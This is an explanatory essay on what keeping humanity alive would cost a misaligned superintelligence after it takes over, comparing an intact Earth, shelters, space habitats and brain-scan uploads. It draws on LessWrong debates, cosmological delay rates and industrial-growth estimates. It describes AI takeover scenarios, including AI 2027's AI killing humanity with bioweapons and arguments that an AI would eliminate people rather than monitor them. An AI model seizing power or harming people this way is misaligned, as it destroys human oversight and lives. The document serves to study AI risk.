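# What keeping humanity alive would cost a superintelligence, from an intact Earth to stored brain scans

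## The question and the options compared

Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen to people if a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, took control of the world without sharing human goals. Some expect it to let people live because humanity needs very little of the matter and energy it could in time draw from a vast number of stars. On this view, the AI would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, or if it expected someone else to compensate it for doing so.

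The claim depends on what counts as letting people live. In the bleaker ending of *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in the major cities in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Robots then scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 a memory bank holds the scans and human genomes, while bioengineered creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, spend their days in offices approving of everything. In the ordinary sense, this AI has killed everyone. But it took some trouble to keep a record from which it could bring people back if the technology works, so someone who had predicted that it would care a little could claim to have been right.

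The argument in its present form is only a few years old, and most of it took place on the forum LessWrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) to explain why an AI with no interest in people would destroy them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that an AI gains so little by killing people that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, then attacked the popular idea that the size of the solar system makes the Earth safe, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought an AI would more likely than not have a small motive to keep people alive.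 He ranked the ways of acting on that motive by how much the AI would have to give up. Preserving the Earth would require the most, keeping people physically alive without it would require less, and keeping them only as minds on a computer would require the least. He described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and the same caution applies to the whole exchange.

### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

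A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Greenblatt uses "takeover" only for cases in which such AIs, under no human group's control, seize effectively all power without buying it from people in deals that the AIs then mostly keep. The AIs would then decide what happens to people. People might or might not die, and they could die even if the AIs did not hate them.

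Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, material and computers. In *AI 2027*, the AI's main goal is to keep doing research, so it builds factories that build robots that build more factories. This industrial expansion starts on Earth, where people live, because the mines and power stations are already there. It then spreads to the rest of the solar system and to other stars.

The danger to them begins early. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, so an industry that kept growing on the Earth's surface would eventually make the planet too hot to live on. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans as one possible by-product. Industry would also cause pollution and take up land. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and grows too fast to keep its pollution down. Christiano considers this kind of ruin more plausible and more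 important than anything an AI might do to the Sun.

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm (sometimes called a Dyson sphere or shell), a mass of orbiting collectors that captures most of a star's light. The collectors would use the sunlight and give off the energy as infrared. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze as a result. Even if the infrared kept the planet warm, no plant could live on infrared light.

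The AI could leave a small gap in the swarm for the Earth. But Yudkowsky points out that an AI that cares about nothing on Earth would lose a little energy by doing so and get nothing in return. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, who could give any particular stranger the same share of his fortune without noticing, but doesn't. Arnault can easily afford the gift, but that doesn't make him want to give it, and the same is true of most things he could buy for that sum.

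Soares argues that an AI could take the Sun, the asteroids and Earth's biosphere, even though the asteroids hold far more resources than the biosphere. The biosphere would be worth taking as long as it yielded more energy than harvesting it used. He also argues that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks an AI would find it easier to get rid of them than to monitor them well enough to prevent it. Christiano disagrees where the AI is very powerful, since it could then protect itself against people using very few resources. Being useful would not protect people for long either. Cars eliminated most of the demand for horses, and the horses that remain are alive largely because some people like horses.

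One commenter on Soares's essay objects that taking people apart for their atoms presupposes a kind of nanotechnology that may never work. That is a fair objection to disassembly, but the dangers from heat and pollution would remain, because they require only ordinary industry on an enormous scale. An AI that did not want to expand at all would be a better way to avoid these dangers, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for one, because a more driven AI solves harder problems and earns more. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold power, expansion goes ahead as soon as some of them want it, unless they reach an agreement or the others fight them.

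The conditional argument looks sound. If an AI has full control, a drive to expand and no reason of any kind to keep people alive, then people die. Soares accepts this, and so does Greenblatt, who thinks literal extinction is unlikely. They disagree about whether the AI would really have no reason. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully solving the problem of giving it the right goals. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that he knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all.

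### What an AI might keep

If the AI does have some slight reason to keep humanity alive, its behaviour depends on what that reason is about. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they describe an AI that builds people a small habitable world, one that edits people to suit its taste, and one that moves their digitized brains into a simulation. They offer these as illustrations of how slight caring could go wrong, not as forecasts. These examples and the outcomes that Greenblatt and others discuss suggest five options, one of which has two forms.

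| Option | Living bodies | The same people | Society | Self-government | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, within limits the AI sets | Yes |
| Shelters on Earth | Yes | Those who get in | A dependent remnant | Little | No |
| Space habitats | Yes | Those who move | Yes, resettled | Possible | Only what goes along |
| Brain scans, running | No | Disputed | Simulated | Depends on who controls the computer | Simulated at best |
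| Brain scans, paused | No | Disputed, and they experience nothing | No | No | No |
| Re-creation without a scan | Possibly, new ones | No | A new one or an imitation | Possible | Possibly, from stored genomes |

On an intact Earth, the climate, oceans, farmland and sunlight stay within the range that people and ecosystems need, so eight billion people can carry on living where they are. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, asks it to choose this option by sparing humanity and leaving alone the ecological conditions that humanity depends on. People would still lose the rest of the universe and any say over what happens there, and the AI would presumably at least stop them from building a rival.

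People could still govern themselves in what was left to them, according to the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Physics governs everything people do without coercing anyone's will, and a superintelligence could likewise shape the world around people and leave their decisions to them. This shows that self-government is possible under such an AI, but not that the AI would allow it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two cases in which the forests and cities are in good order but the AI interferes with how people's values develop. In one, it holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In the other, it lets their values change but steers the change toward its own odd preferences.

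Greenblatt warns that a small motive to keep people alive might not stop an AI from wrecking the Earth, and might only lead it to put people in shelters first. These would be sealed places on or under the Earth that keep people alive when the environment outside no longer can. In the discussion of his notes, he sketches how this could happen. The AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, then brings people inside, pausing its expansion if necessary so that environmental damage doesn't kill them first. It then finishes expanding and improves the shelters as its resources grow. The people inside keep their bodies, their memories and one another's company, but they lose the living world, their cities and nearly all their independence, since they rely on the AI even for air. How many people the shelters hold also matters a great deal. An AI that sheltered only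 a few thousand would prevent human extinction while letting almost everyone die, so a prediction that humanity will survive could be correct even if most people don't.

Relocation to space deserves more attention than it gets in this debate. A habitat is a built settlement in space with its own air, water and food and usually artificial gravity, which rotation can provide. The writers quoted so far hardly discuss habitats. Soares allows that humanity might end up in an alien zoo or, with luck, with a star. Greenblatt thinks that a patient AI could easily spare a whole star for people some decades after the takeover. But people with bodies would need habitats around any star without a habitable planet. Life there could be much freer than in a shelter, because a society with its own solar collectors and workshops could add new settlements and run at least its internal affairs. The Earth would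 be gone, along with every wild ecosystem that nobody had managed to move. An AI could also keep people in shelters during the worst years of the expansion and move them to habitats afterwards.

Keeping people as data requires a technology that does not yet exist for humans. A brain scan here means a stored record of a brain detailed enough to run that person's mind on a computer. An upload is a scan that a computer is running. Uploads could remember their childhoods, talk to each other and live in a simulated landscape, but they would be at the mercy of whoever controlled the computer. Yudkowsky and Soares picture an AI that puts everyone's digitized brains into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the environment become dictators until the stars die out.

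A paused upload, which the AI stores without running, has no experiences. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* called this effectively the same as being dead, because the chance of anyone ever restarting it is tiny. Greenblatt agreed about uploads that never run again, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run them would do so, because running some takes few resources. He imagines an AI that gathers people and scans them before they die, whereas the robots in *AI 2027* scan corpses. People disagree about whether even a running upload is the person whose brain it copies. For Greenblatt, the answer depends partly on consent, and he counts an upload as a death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection.

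The last option is to recreate people without scanning anyone. An AI could keep human genomes and grow new people from them centuries later, or use books, letters and films to simulate people much like those who once lived. It could also restore some plants and animals, since a memory bank like the one in *AI 2027* would hold their genomes. The species might return in this way, but nobody alive at the time of the takeover would. Greenblatt does not count such later humans when he asks whether humanity has gone extinct. Soares does not count a world where the AI builds an optimized facsimile of humanity as one where it "doesn't kill us".

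A parable he wrote in 2023 is about how little such a facsimile might share with people. The book's supplement reprints it under *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* In the parable, an AI burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun, and fills galaxy after galaxy with vaguely human-shaped puppets that perform without an audience. Its drives came from its training, and they concern something that looks a little like people.

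## How the cost to the AI is measured

Keeping people alive can cost an AI resources in three ways. Its expansion may start later or go more slowly. It has to leave the survivors some matter and energy for good. It also has to guard them, or accept some risk that they will cause trouble. All three losses can be put on one scale, as shares of the AI's reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to before cosmic expansion carries the rest away:

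total share lost ≈ (share lost per year of delay × years of delay) + share set aside + share lost to guarding

Adding the three together is accurate enough when all of them are tiny. A slowdown also counts as a delay. If protecting people made the AI's industry grow at nine-tenths of its usual rate, growth that would have taken nine years would take ten, a delay of one year.

### What a year of delay costs

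The expansion of the space between galaxies is speeding up, so a ship that leaves today could reach some galaxies that a ship leaving later never could. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated the limit, stating distances as they are today so that later expansion doesn't change them. A ray of light that set out at the Big Bang would have covered 46.4 billion light years by now, and would cover 62.9 billion if it travelled forever. A ray that sets out today would cover only the remaining 16.5 billion, so nothing leaving Earth from now on will ever reach a galaxy now farther away than that.

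A ray that leaves next year will fall about one light year short of that. The reachable region is a sphere, and the volume of a sphere goes up with the cube of its radius, so the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost:

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 part in 5.5 billion per year

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. He calculates that the sphere holds about 17.5 billion galaxies and that about three of them become unreachable each year. He rounds the total to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain. The figure of three comes from his average density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube of space a million light years on each side. The outermost layer of the sphere, one light year thick, has the volume of about 3,400 such cubes, so it holds about three galaxies.

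Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, studied how a civilization could send self-copying probes to other galaxies, and they put far fewer within reach. They count 4.13 billion galaxies for probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Part of the difference is that they include only bright galaxies, which gives them less than half of Ord's density. The rest comes from how the probes travel. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe, so one launched at 99% of light speed gets 13.3 billion light years away. It would get 16.3 billion if it kept topping up its speed, as Ord assumes. (Their stated density and distances actually give about a tenth fewer galaxies than they report, which makes no difference here.)

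They don't give a yearly loss, but their distances set an upper limit on it. A probe that leaves a year late falls short by at most the distance it would have covered in that year. That is at most 1 part in 4.5 billion of the reachable volume at 99% of light speed, and at most 1 part in 2.7 billion at 50%. Probe speed therefore changes the share lost per year by a factor of two at most, though it greatly affects the number of galaxies within reach. That share also changes little if late arrivals are worth nothing. Light would take less than 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in Ord's sphere, and if only those counted, the loss from a year's delay would be 1 part in 4.4 billion.

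The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on "astronomical waste", in a version edited by Pablo (2023), gives a rougher figure of maybe a billionth of all attainable value over a decade. Ord's rate gives nearly two billionths over the same period, which is close given how rough the entry's figure is.

| What the AI gives up | Share of reachable resources | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One day of delay | 1 part in 2 trillion | 0.009 |
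| One month of delay | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.27 |
| One year of delay | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3.2 |
| One average star, forever | 1 part in 10²¹ to 10²³ | A fifty-billionth or less |

The fractions of a galaxy are averages. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups and clusters, so they go out of reach in clumps.

The AI also loses starlight while it waits. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year it gives off roughly 1 part in 5 billion of its remaining light, about the same as the share of galaxies lost each year. If the AI could use only starlight, this would roughly double the loss from delay around stars like the Sun, and add less around small stars that burn for trillions of years. But Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole releases 5.7%. If the AI could extract energy on that scale, the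 wasted starlight would hardly matter.

The yearly rate depends on an assumption about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord uses the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy never changes. Results from DESI, an instrument that maps galaxies to trace the history of the expansion, cast some doubt on that. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review of the findings, reports that the evidence for changing dark energy reaches 4.2 standard deviations but is considerably weaker with some sets of supernova data. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) tests a model in which the acceleration is only temporary. The evidence for this model over the standard one is inconclusive with two supernova catalogues and weak with a third.

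If the acceleration did end, the AI could eventually reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and waiting would not put any of them permanently out of reach. Delay would still waste starlight and give any other civilizations more time to reach distant galaxies first. If dark energy grew stronger instead, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, which would give the AI more reason to hurry. The evidence for either possibility is too weak to replace Ord's rate, but that rate depends on its cosmological assumptions being correct.

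### A month against a star

Greenblatt writes in notes for Redwood Research that the slowdown is probably the largest part of the cost of keeping people physically alive. A temporary slowdown can cost more than a permanent gift of land or sunlight because it affects the whole reachable universe, while the gift comes out of one small corner of it.

Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. At 1 part in 5.5 billion per year, between 5,800 and 580,000 of them go out of reach every second. An AI that gives people an average star forever therefore loses no more than it would from a delay of about two ten-thousandths of a second. In a month's delay, it would lose at least 15 billion stars. The Sun is brighter than most stars, but by Ord's figures it gives off only 1 part in 10²⁰ of the starlight within reach, so giving it up is equivalent to a delay of less than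 two thousandths of a second.

A patient AI, which values a resource equally whenever it arrives, would much rather give up a star than pause for a month. An impatient AI would weigh the two differently. Even for a patient AI, a pause causes a large loss only if the AI would otherwise have left already. Ord argues that a civilization should wait a year if that made its ships even 1 part in 5 billion faster, or improved its chance of success by that much. An AI might therefore spend years perfecting its probes. If it could protect people during those years without slowing the work, protecting them would cause no delay.

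Guarding the survivors takes very little energy. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them, but a commenter on his essay replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If each person's guards used a kilowatt, ten times what a resting human body uses, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or 2 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

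The bigger worry for the AI is that the guards might fail. A year of delay reduces its expected gains by as much as a 1-in-5.5-billion chance of losing everything. If the survivors raised its risk of total defeat by one in a billion, the expected loss would exceed that from five years of delay and would be the largest part of the total. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to much less than one in a billion. Serious inconvenience is also much less bad than total defeat, so the expected loss would be smaller still. That seems right for an AI with a whole solar system's resources. It is much less clear for one that has only just taken power and still depends on a few data centres and factories.

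### The published estimates

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources by killing people. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to five and a half years of delay and a trillionth to two days. Separately, Christiano expects that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, though he finds this complicated to estimate because it depends on how quickly AI develops. A month's delay corresponds to 1 part in 66 billion, well within his range.

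He adds that on the view of AI development associated with Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, which he finds implausible, the delay would be more like hours or days. The cost would then mostly fall below his range, since a day is half a trillionth and an hour is 1 part in 48 trillion. This is awkward for anyone who expects both a very sudden takeoff and certain extinction, because the faster an AI can build up its industry, the less time it loses by looking after people on the way. Soares and Yudkowsky can accept that, because their case depends on the AI having no wish to spare people, however low the cost.

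Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the total cost at "probably well less than one billionth" of the resources that the AIs will eventually have. This fits his delay estimates, since even a full year's delay would lose less than a fifth of a billionth. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably also take less than a billionth, which is equivalent to a delay of at most five and a half years. He suggests that keeping people only as uploads would take something like a trillionth, equivalent to two days' delay, and possibly less.

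These two estimates are not independent. Both men derive a tiny share from a short delay, and neither shows a calculation for the one-month figure. The rate at which galaxies go out of reach is much better understood than how long an AI would have to hold back. But the cost would still be tiny if the delay were much longer than a month. A delay a hundred times longer, a little over eight years, would cost 1.5 parts in a billion, and a century would cost 1 part in 55 million.

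### What the share is a share of

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts the cost of leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for the Earth at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's income. This is about half of Greenblatt's billionth, but the two figures are fractions of different totals. Yudkowsky's is the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. Greenblatt's is a share of everything the AI will ever reach, and it amounts to about 18 galaxies. Since the Sun provides 1 part in 10²⁰ of the reachable starlight, the Earth's sunlight is about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of it. Measured against the same total, Greenblatt's figure is more than 10²⁰ times Yudkowsky's.

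Either writer's total can be right, depending on how far the AI spreads. The Sun's output would be nearly all the energy available to an AI that had not yet left the solar system, or never meant to, but only an early and very small part of what an AI that spreads to billions of galaxies would collect. Yudkowsky naturally chose the Sun because his opponents were talking about the solar system, and his comparison with Bernard Arnault works with any total.

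Christiano uses yet another total, the world's current annual output, when he says that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. The figure illustrates how little people would notice such an expense, and he lists things on which most societies would spend far more, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. But a trillionth of the reachable universe is at least a billion stars, and whether an AI would consider that negligible depends on what it wants the stars for.

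The total also depends on the speed of the probes. Ord calculates that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter. One star would then be a thousand times as large a share of what the AI could have, though the AI would still lose about the same share as before from a month's delay. Even then, it would lose less by giving up the star than by waiting a fifth of a second.

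### Why the price falls with time

The delay a shelter causes depends on when the AI has to build it. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an industry could take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where other machines make it into solar collectors, and the collectors beam energy back to speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the system turns a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that new collectors take five years to build and move into place. Under these assumptions, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

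On these assumptions, the power supply grows from about 3 billion watts, the output of three large nuclear reactors, to more than 10²⁶ watts. That takes about 55 doublings, one every seven months on average. If keeping people alive in shelters took ten kilowatts per person, a round number for illustration rather than an estimate, eight billion people would need 80 trillion watts, almost seven times what Ord says humanity uses today. At the start, that is nearly 27,000 times the industry's entire supply, so the AI could not shelter everyone even if it used every panel to do so. By the end, it is less than a trillionth of the supply.

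The same growth rate can be used to convert the resources the AI gives up into a delay. An AI that gives up half of its machines while its industry is doubling every seven months falls seven months behind and loses about 1 part in 10 billion of its reachable resources. Giving up 1% delays it by three days, and giving up a millionth delays it by less than half a minute. Christiano's figure of a one-month delay would correspond to using about a tenth of everything the AI had built so far. These calculations assume that the AI gives up resources for the shelters only once and that its industry then grows as before. If the AI also had to limit mining or power generation to protect the people outside, it would lose more time.

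A swarm like the one made from Mercury would block little sunlight until the last few years of its construction, so the AI would already have enormous resources before it had to choose between its collectors and the Earth's daylight. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if the part of each probe that copies itself weighs only 30 grams, the completed swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with about six hours of sunlight, even in the most demanding of their designs. With 500-ton copying machines, it would need up to 11,400 years of sunlight. In the 30-gram case, anything the AI left for people in the solar system after the launch would not delay its expansion to other galaxies.

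So an AI that wants to spare people using little of its industry has a reason to put off most of the work. After two years of growth at this rate, the same shelter would take up about one-eleventh as large a share of its industry. But people need protection from that industry's heat and pollution as soon as they become dangerous, however much the AI has built by then. The AI loses only seconds if it can house everyone with a millionth of its machines when the danger arrives, but months if housing everyone would take half of them. An AI unwilling to lose months could shorten the delay by housing fewer people.

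## Leaving the Earth and its civilization intact

An AI that leaves the Earth intact can't save time by supporting fewer people, as it could if it kept them in shelters, because everyone relies on the same climate, oceans and sunlight. It has to give up the light that falls on the planet and the rock the planet is made of, and keep its own industry from overheating the surface. To preserve civilization too, it must leave people enough of their economy to live on and enough freedom to run it.

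### Sunlight

The Earth catches as much light as a flat disc of the same radius would. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Sun, so the Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of that sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.37 million m)² ÷ (4 × (149.6 billion m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is 1 part in 2.2 billion, or about 174,000 trillion watts.

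The gap for this light would have to move with the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth does, so each would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed between the Earth and the Sun. The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth, because the Sun is. For people to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let through 1 part in 73,000 of the Sun's light, which is 30,000 times the Earth's share. The AI could capture nearly all of the excess by placing more collectors farther out, around the beam that reaches the Earth.

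Heat is a bigger problem than light. If a nearly complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit gave off its infrared evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared from the swarm as it receives sunlight through the gap. This would double the Earth's energy supply and warm it by more than 50 °C. The AI would therefore have to point its radiators away from the Earth or put a screen near the planet to block the infrared. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a question posted to LessWrong, mentions a simpler approach, in which an AI nice enough to spare the Earth redirects sunlight to it, probably using few resources. None of this looks difficult for something that can build a Dyson swarm, but the AI would have to do it deliberately, because merely leaving the Earth alone could still kill everyone on it.

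Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. If Arnault paid for everything that cost $77, he would run out of money before he reached three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't buy the sunlight either, comparing the attempt to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything, but that doesn't guarantee that people could produce more with the sunlight than the AI could by taking it.

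One commenter on the essay objects that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not for a gift. In the commenter's version of the analogy, Arnault seizes a company that earns its founder $77 a year and builds it into one that earns $170 billion. The founder then asks for a pension of $77 a year so as not to starve. The commenter expects the real Arnault would agree. Another commenter points out that Arnault wouldn't have to do the same for billions of others, because there is only one Earth to save.

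A third commenter replies that many others could make the same claim. The AI's own earlier versions might each want an Earth, and people set a poor example by driving other species extinct. The pension story makes the request more sympathetic and removes the worry about billions of other possible gifts. But it works because Arnault is human and probably feels that taking someone's livelihood is worse than refusing to give money away. An AI that cared only about how much energy it ended up with would see no difference between the two. Yudkowsky's argument is meant for an AI like that, and it succeeds against the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people.

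### Waste heat

Long before a swarm could dim the Sun, industry on the ground could make the Earth too hot. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the fact that the Earth has to radiate away as much energy as it takes in. It absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, which averages 238 watts per square metre over the whole surface. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If industry adds heat to the sunlight, the temperature therefore rises with the fourth root of the total:

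new temperature = 288 K × (1 + added heat ÷ 238)^(1/4)

Here 288 K, or about 15 °C, is the Earth's average surface temperature today. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, a steady 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the planet, that is only 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much. (Ord's lower figure for human energy use would postpone each of the temperatures below by less than one doubling.)

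| Doublings of today's energy use | Power, in trillions of watts | Added heat, in watts per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 4 | 330 | 0.6 | 0.2 °C |
| 6 | 1,300 | 2.6 | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 5,200 | 10 | 3 °C |
| 10 | 21,000 | 41 | 12 °C |
| 14 | 340,000 | 655 | 113 °C |

This warming adds to what greenhouse gases cause. After six doublings, waste heat adds about as much energy as those gases do now. After eight, it warms the planet by 3 °C, enough to severely damage farming and ecosystems, and after fourteen the oceans boil. A Dyson swarm would need about 44 doublings and would capture less than 1% of the Sun's light until about the 37th.

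The formula probably understates the danger, because it assumes that the atmosphere keeps trapping the same share of heat, whereas warmer air holds more water vapour and so traps more. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialized regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre. The simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C of warming, compared with 0.36 °C from the formula. So an AI that wanted to keep the climate safe would do better to stop at four or five doublings than at seven or eight.

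These figures are for energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, such as nuclear or fossil energy. Solar panels use sunlight that already reaches the Earth, so they add heat only insofar as they are darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, covering all land with panels that reflect 5% of the light would warm the planet by about 7 °C. This estimate is too high, because much of the sunlight the Earth reflects bounces off clouds, which would still be there. But panels on icecaps, which *AI 2027* describes, would add more heat than most, because ice reflects so much light.

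Fossil fuels would become a problem well before waste heat did. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder (2026) used US economic data to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He found that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. There is enough coal to continue, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. An AI that wanted to protect the Earth would therefore have to give up fossil fuels before the economy had doubled twice.

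With factories running around the clock, Binder's economy doubles in about ten and a half months using fossil fuels at today's costs, or about eighteen months using solar power and batteries at the costs projected for 2030. Avoiding fossil fuels for two doublings would delay the AI by about sixteen months. Better solar technology would eliminate this delay.

### Growing on Earth or moving early

Binder's estimates of growth depend heavily on technology. With today's production methods and realistic construction times, he finds that an automated economy could double every nine to fourteen months, though the present economy would first need several years to shift from services and consumer goods to mining and heavy industry. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers solar power designed to reproduce itself as fast as possible. The panels have to last only a year, so they can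 be thin and light, and robots do all the work. Even after allowing for the factories and for transport delays, he finds that this system could double every ten days to a month. He doubts that mining or smelting would slow this growth much, but robots and chips might, since they have longer supply chains.

At one doubling a month, the AI would go from today's energy use to a dangerous amount in less than a year. It would also run out of land. Binder calculates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts, just over eight doublings of present energy use. His design would use up the known reserves of some materials sooner, iodine and caesium at around 100 trillion watts and tin at around 1,000 trillion, though he suggests ways around the iodine and caesium shortages. At 1,000 trillion watts, the system would contain 27.5 billion tonnes of iron, more than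 ten times the world's annual steel production. The equipment is designed to last about a year, so people would be living among mines and scrapyards even if the climate stayed stable.

An AI that wants to keep growing eventually has to leave the Earth, whether or not it cares about people. To spare the planet, it has to leave earlier. For instance, it could stop expanding on Earth after four doublings, when solar panels would cover about 5% of the land, slightly less than the area of the Sahara. It would then continue on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids.

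The objection to moving early is that industry would grow more slowly in space, at least at first. The Earth already has mines, power stations, chip factories and ports, whereas everything on the Moon has to come from the Earth or from machines that came from it. Even moving data centres into orbit would be hard. Launching a kilogram there costs roughly $1,500, and *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, estimates that orbital data centres would compete with those on the ground only at around $100. Replacing failed chips in orbit would be impractical, so at current failure rates a data centre would lose 38% of its computing power in five years. Without AI that transforms the economy, Forethought doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

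Once established, industry in space has several advantages over industry on Earth. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, because the sunlight is stronger and almost constant. It also needs no weatherproofing and hardly any storage. Forethought finds cooling much more manageable than critics expect, and estimates that computing in space could grow to a billion times the limit on Earth. Binder's work suggests that panels in constant sunlight, powering machines beside them, would also take much less time to generate the energy used to make them. Most of the energy invested in his solar power system goes into carrying power 1,000 kilometres and storing it for the night.

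The AI also wouldn't need to send much. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, industry starts with about 3 billion watts of power. In the slower of Forethought's two scenarios, SpaceX's Starship rockets put about 4 billion watts of computing into orbit around the Earth in 2031 alone. This suggests that an economy not much larger than today's could launch a first set of machines of roughly the right size, although mining machines for Mercury would have to travel farther and nobody knows how to build them yet.

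Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. The delay depends on how many doublings of its industry the AI forgoes on Earth. Suppose industry doubles every month on Earth and every seven months in space, which is the average rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, and the AI always sends machines into space in proportion to the size of its industry on Earth. If it stops after four doublings on Earth when it could have continued to eight, it has to make up the other four in space. These take 28 months instead of four, so it loses two years. If it had fusion power and would otherwise have continued until the oceans boiled, it would have to make up ten doublings and would lose five years. Even a five-year delay would lose it slightly less than a billionth of the resources it could reach.

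If industry in space doubled every two months instead, the two delays would be four months and ten months. If industry on Earth took a year to double, as it roughly does with today's methods, the AI would gain time by moving to space early. So Greenblatt's figures are plausible, but they require industry to grow either fast in space or fairly slowly on Earth.

Nobody has much evidence about growth in space. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, another research organisation, argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how long they would take to build a given technology. Its main example is the Dyson sphere, and it names only Binder's work on energy as a public attempt at this kind of analysis.

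Moving industry to space also pollutes the Earth. Forethought notes that satellites burning up at the end of their lives leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere, where it may damage the ozone layer. Satellites using 100 billion watts for computing would leave 30 to 70 times as much as the large satellite networks now planned. An AI could avoid this by parking old satellites in higher orbits, though this would take extra fuel. It would make sense to do so, since the AI would eventually put far more than 100 billion watts of computing in space.

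### The Earth's matter and its living things

The Earth has about 1/450 of the total mass of the planets. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares it to a national park, pointing out that people protect at least as large a share of their land. But most of the planets' mass is in Jupiter and Saturn, which consist largely of hydrogen and helium. The Earth makes up half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal within easy reach would give up a much larger share of them by sparing it.

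The Earth would also be difficult to mine. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about a week of the Sun's total energy output, while pulling Mercury apart would take less than an hour and a half's worth. Per kilogram, Mercury's material takes about an eighth as much energy to remove, and there is enough of it to build a Dyson swarm. An AI would have no reason to start with the Earth's interior, and by the time it wanted that material, it could be collecting matter around other stars.

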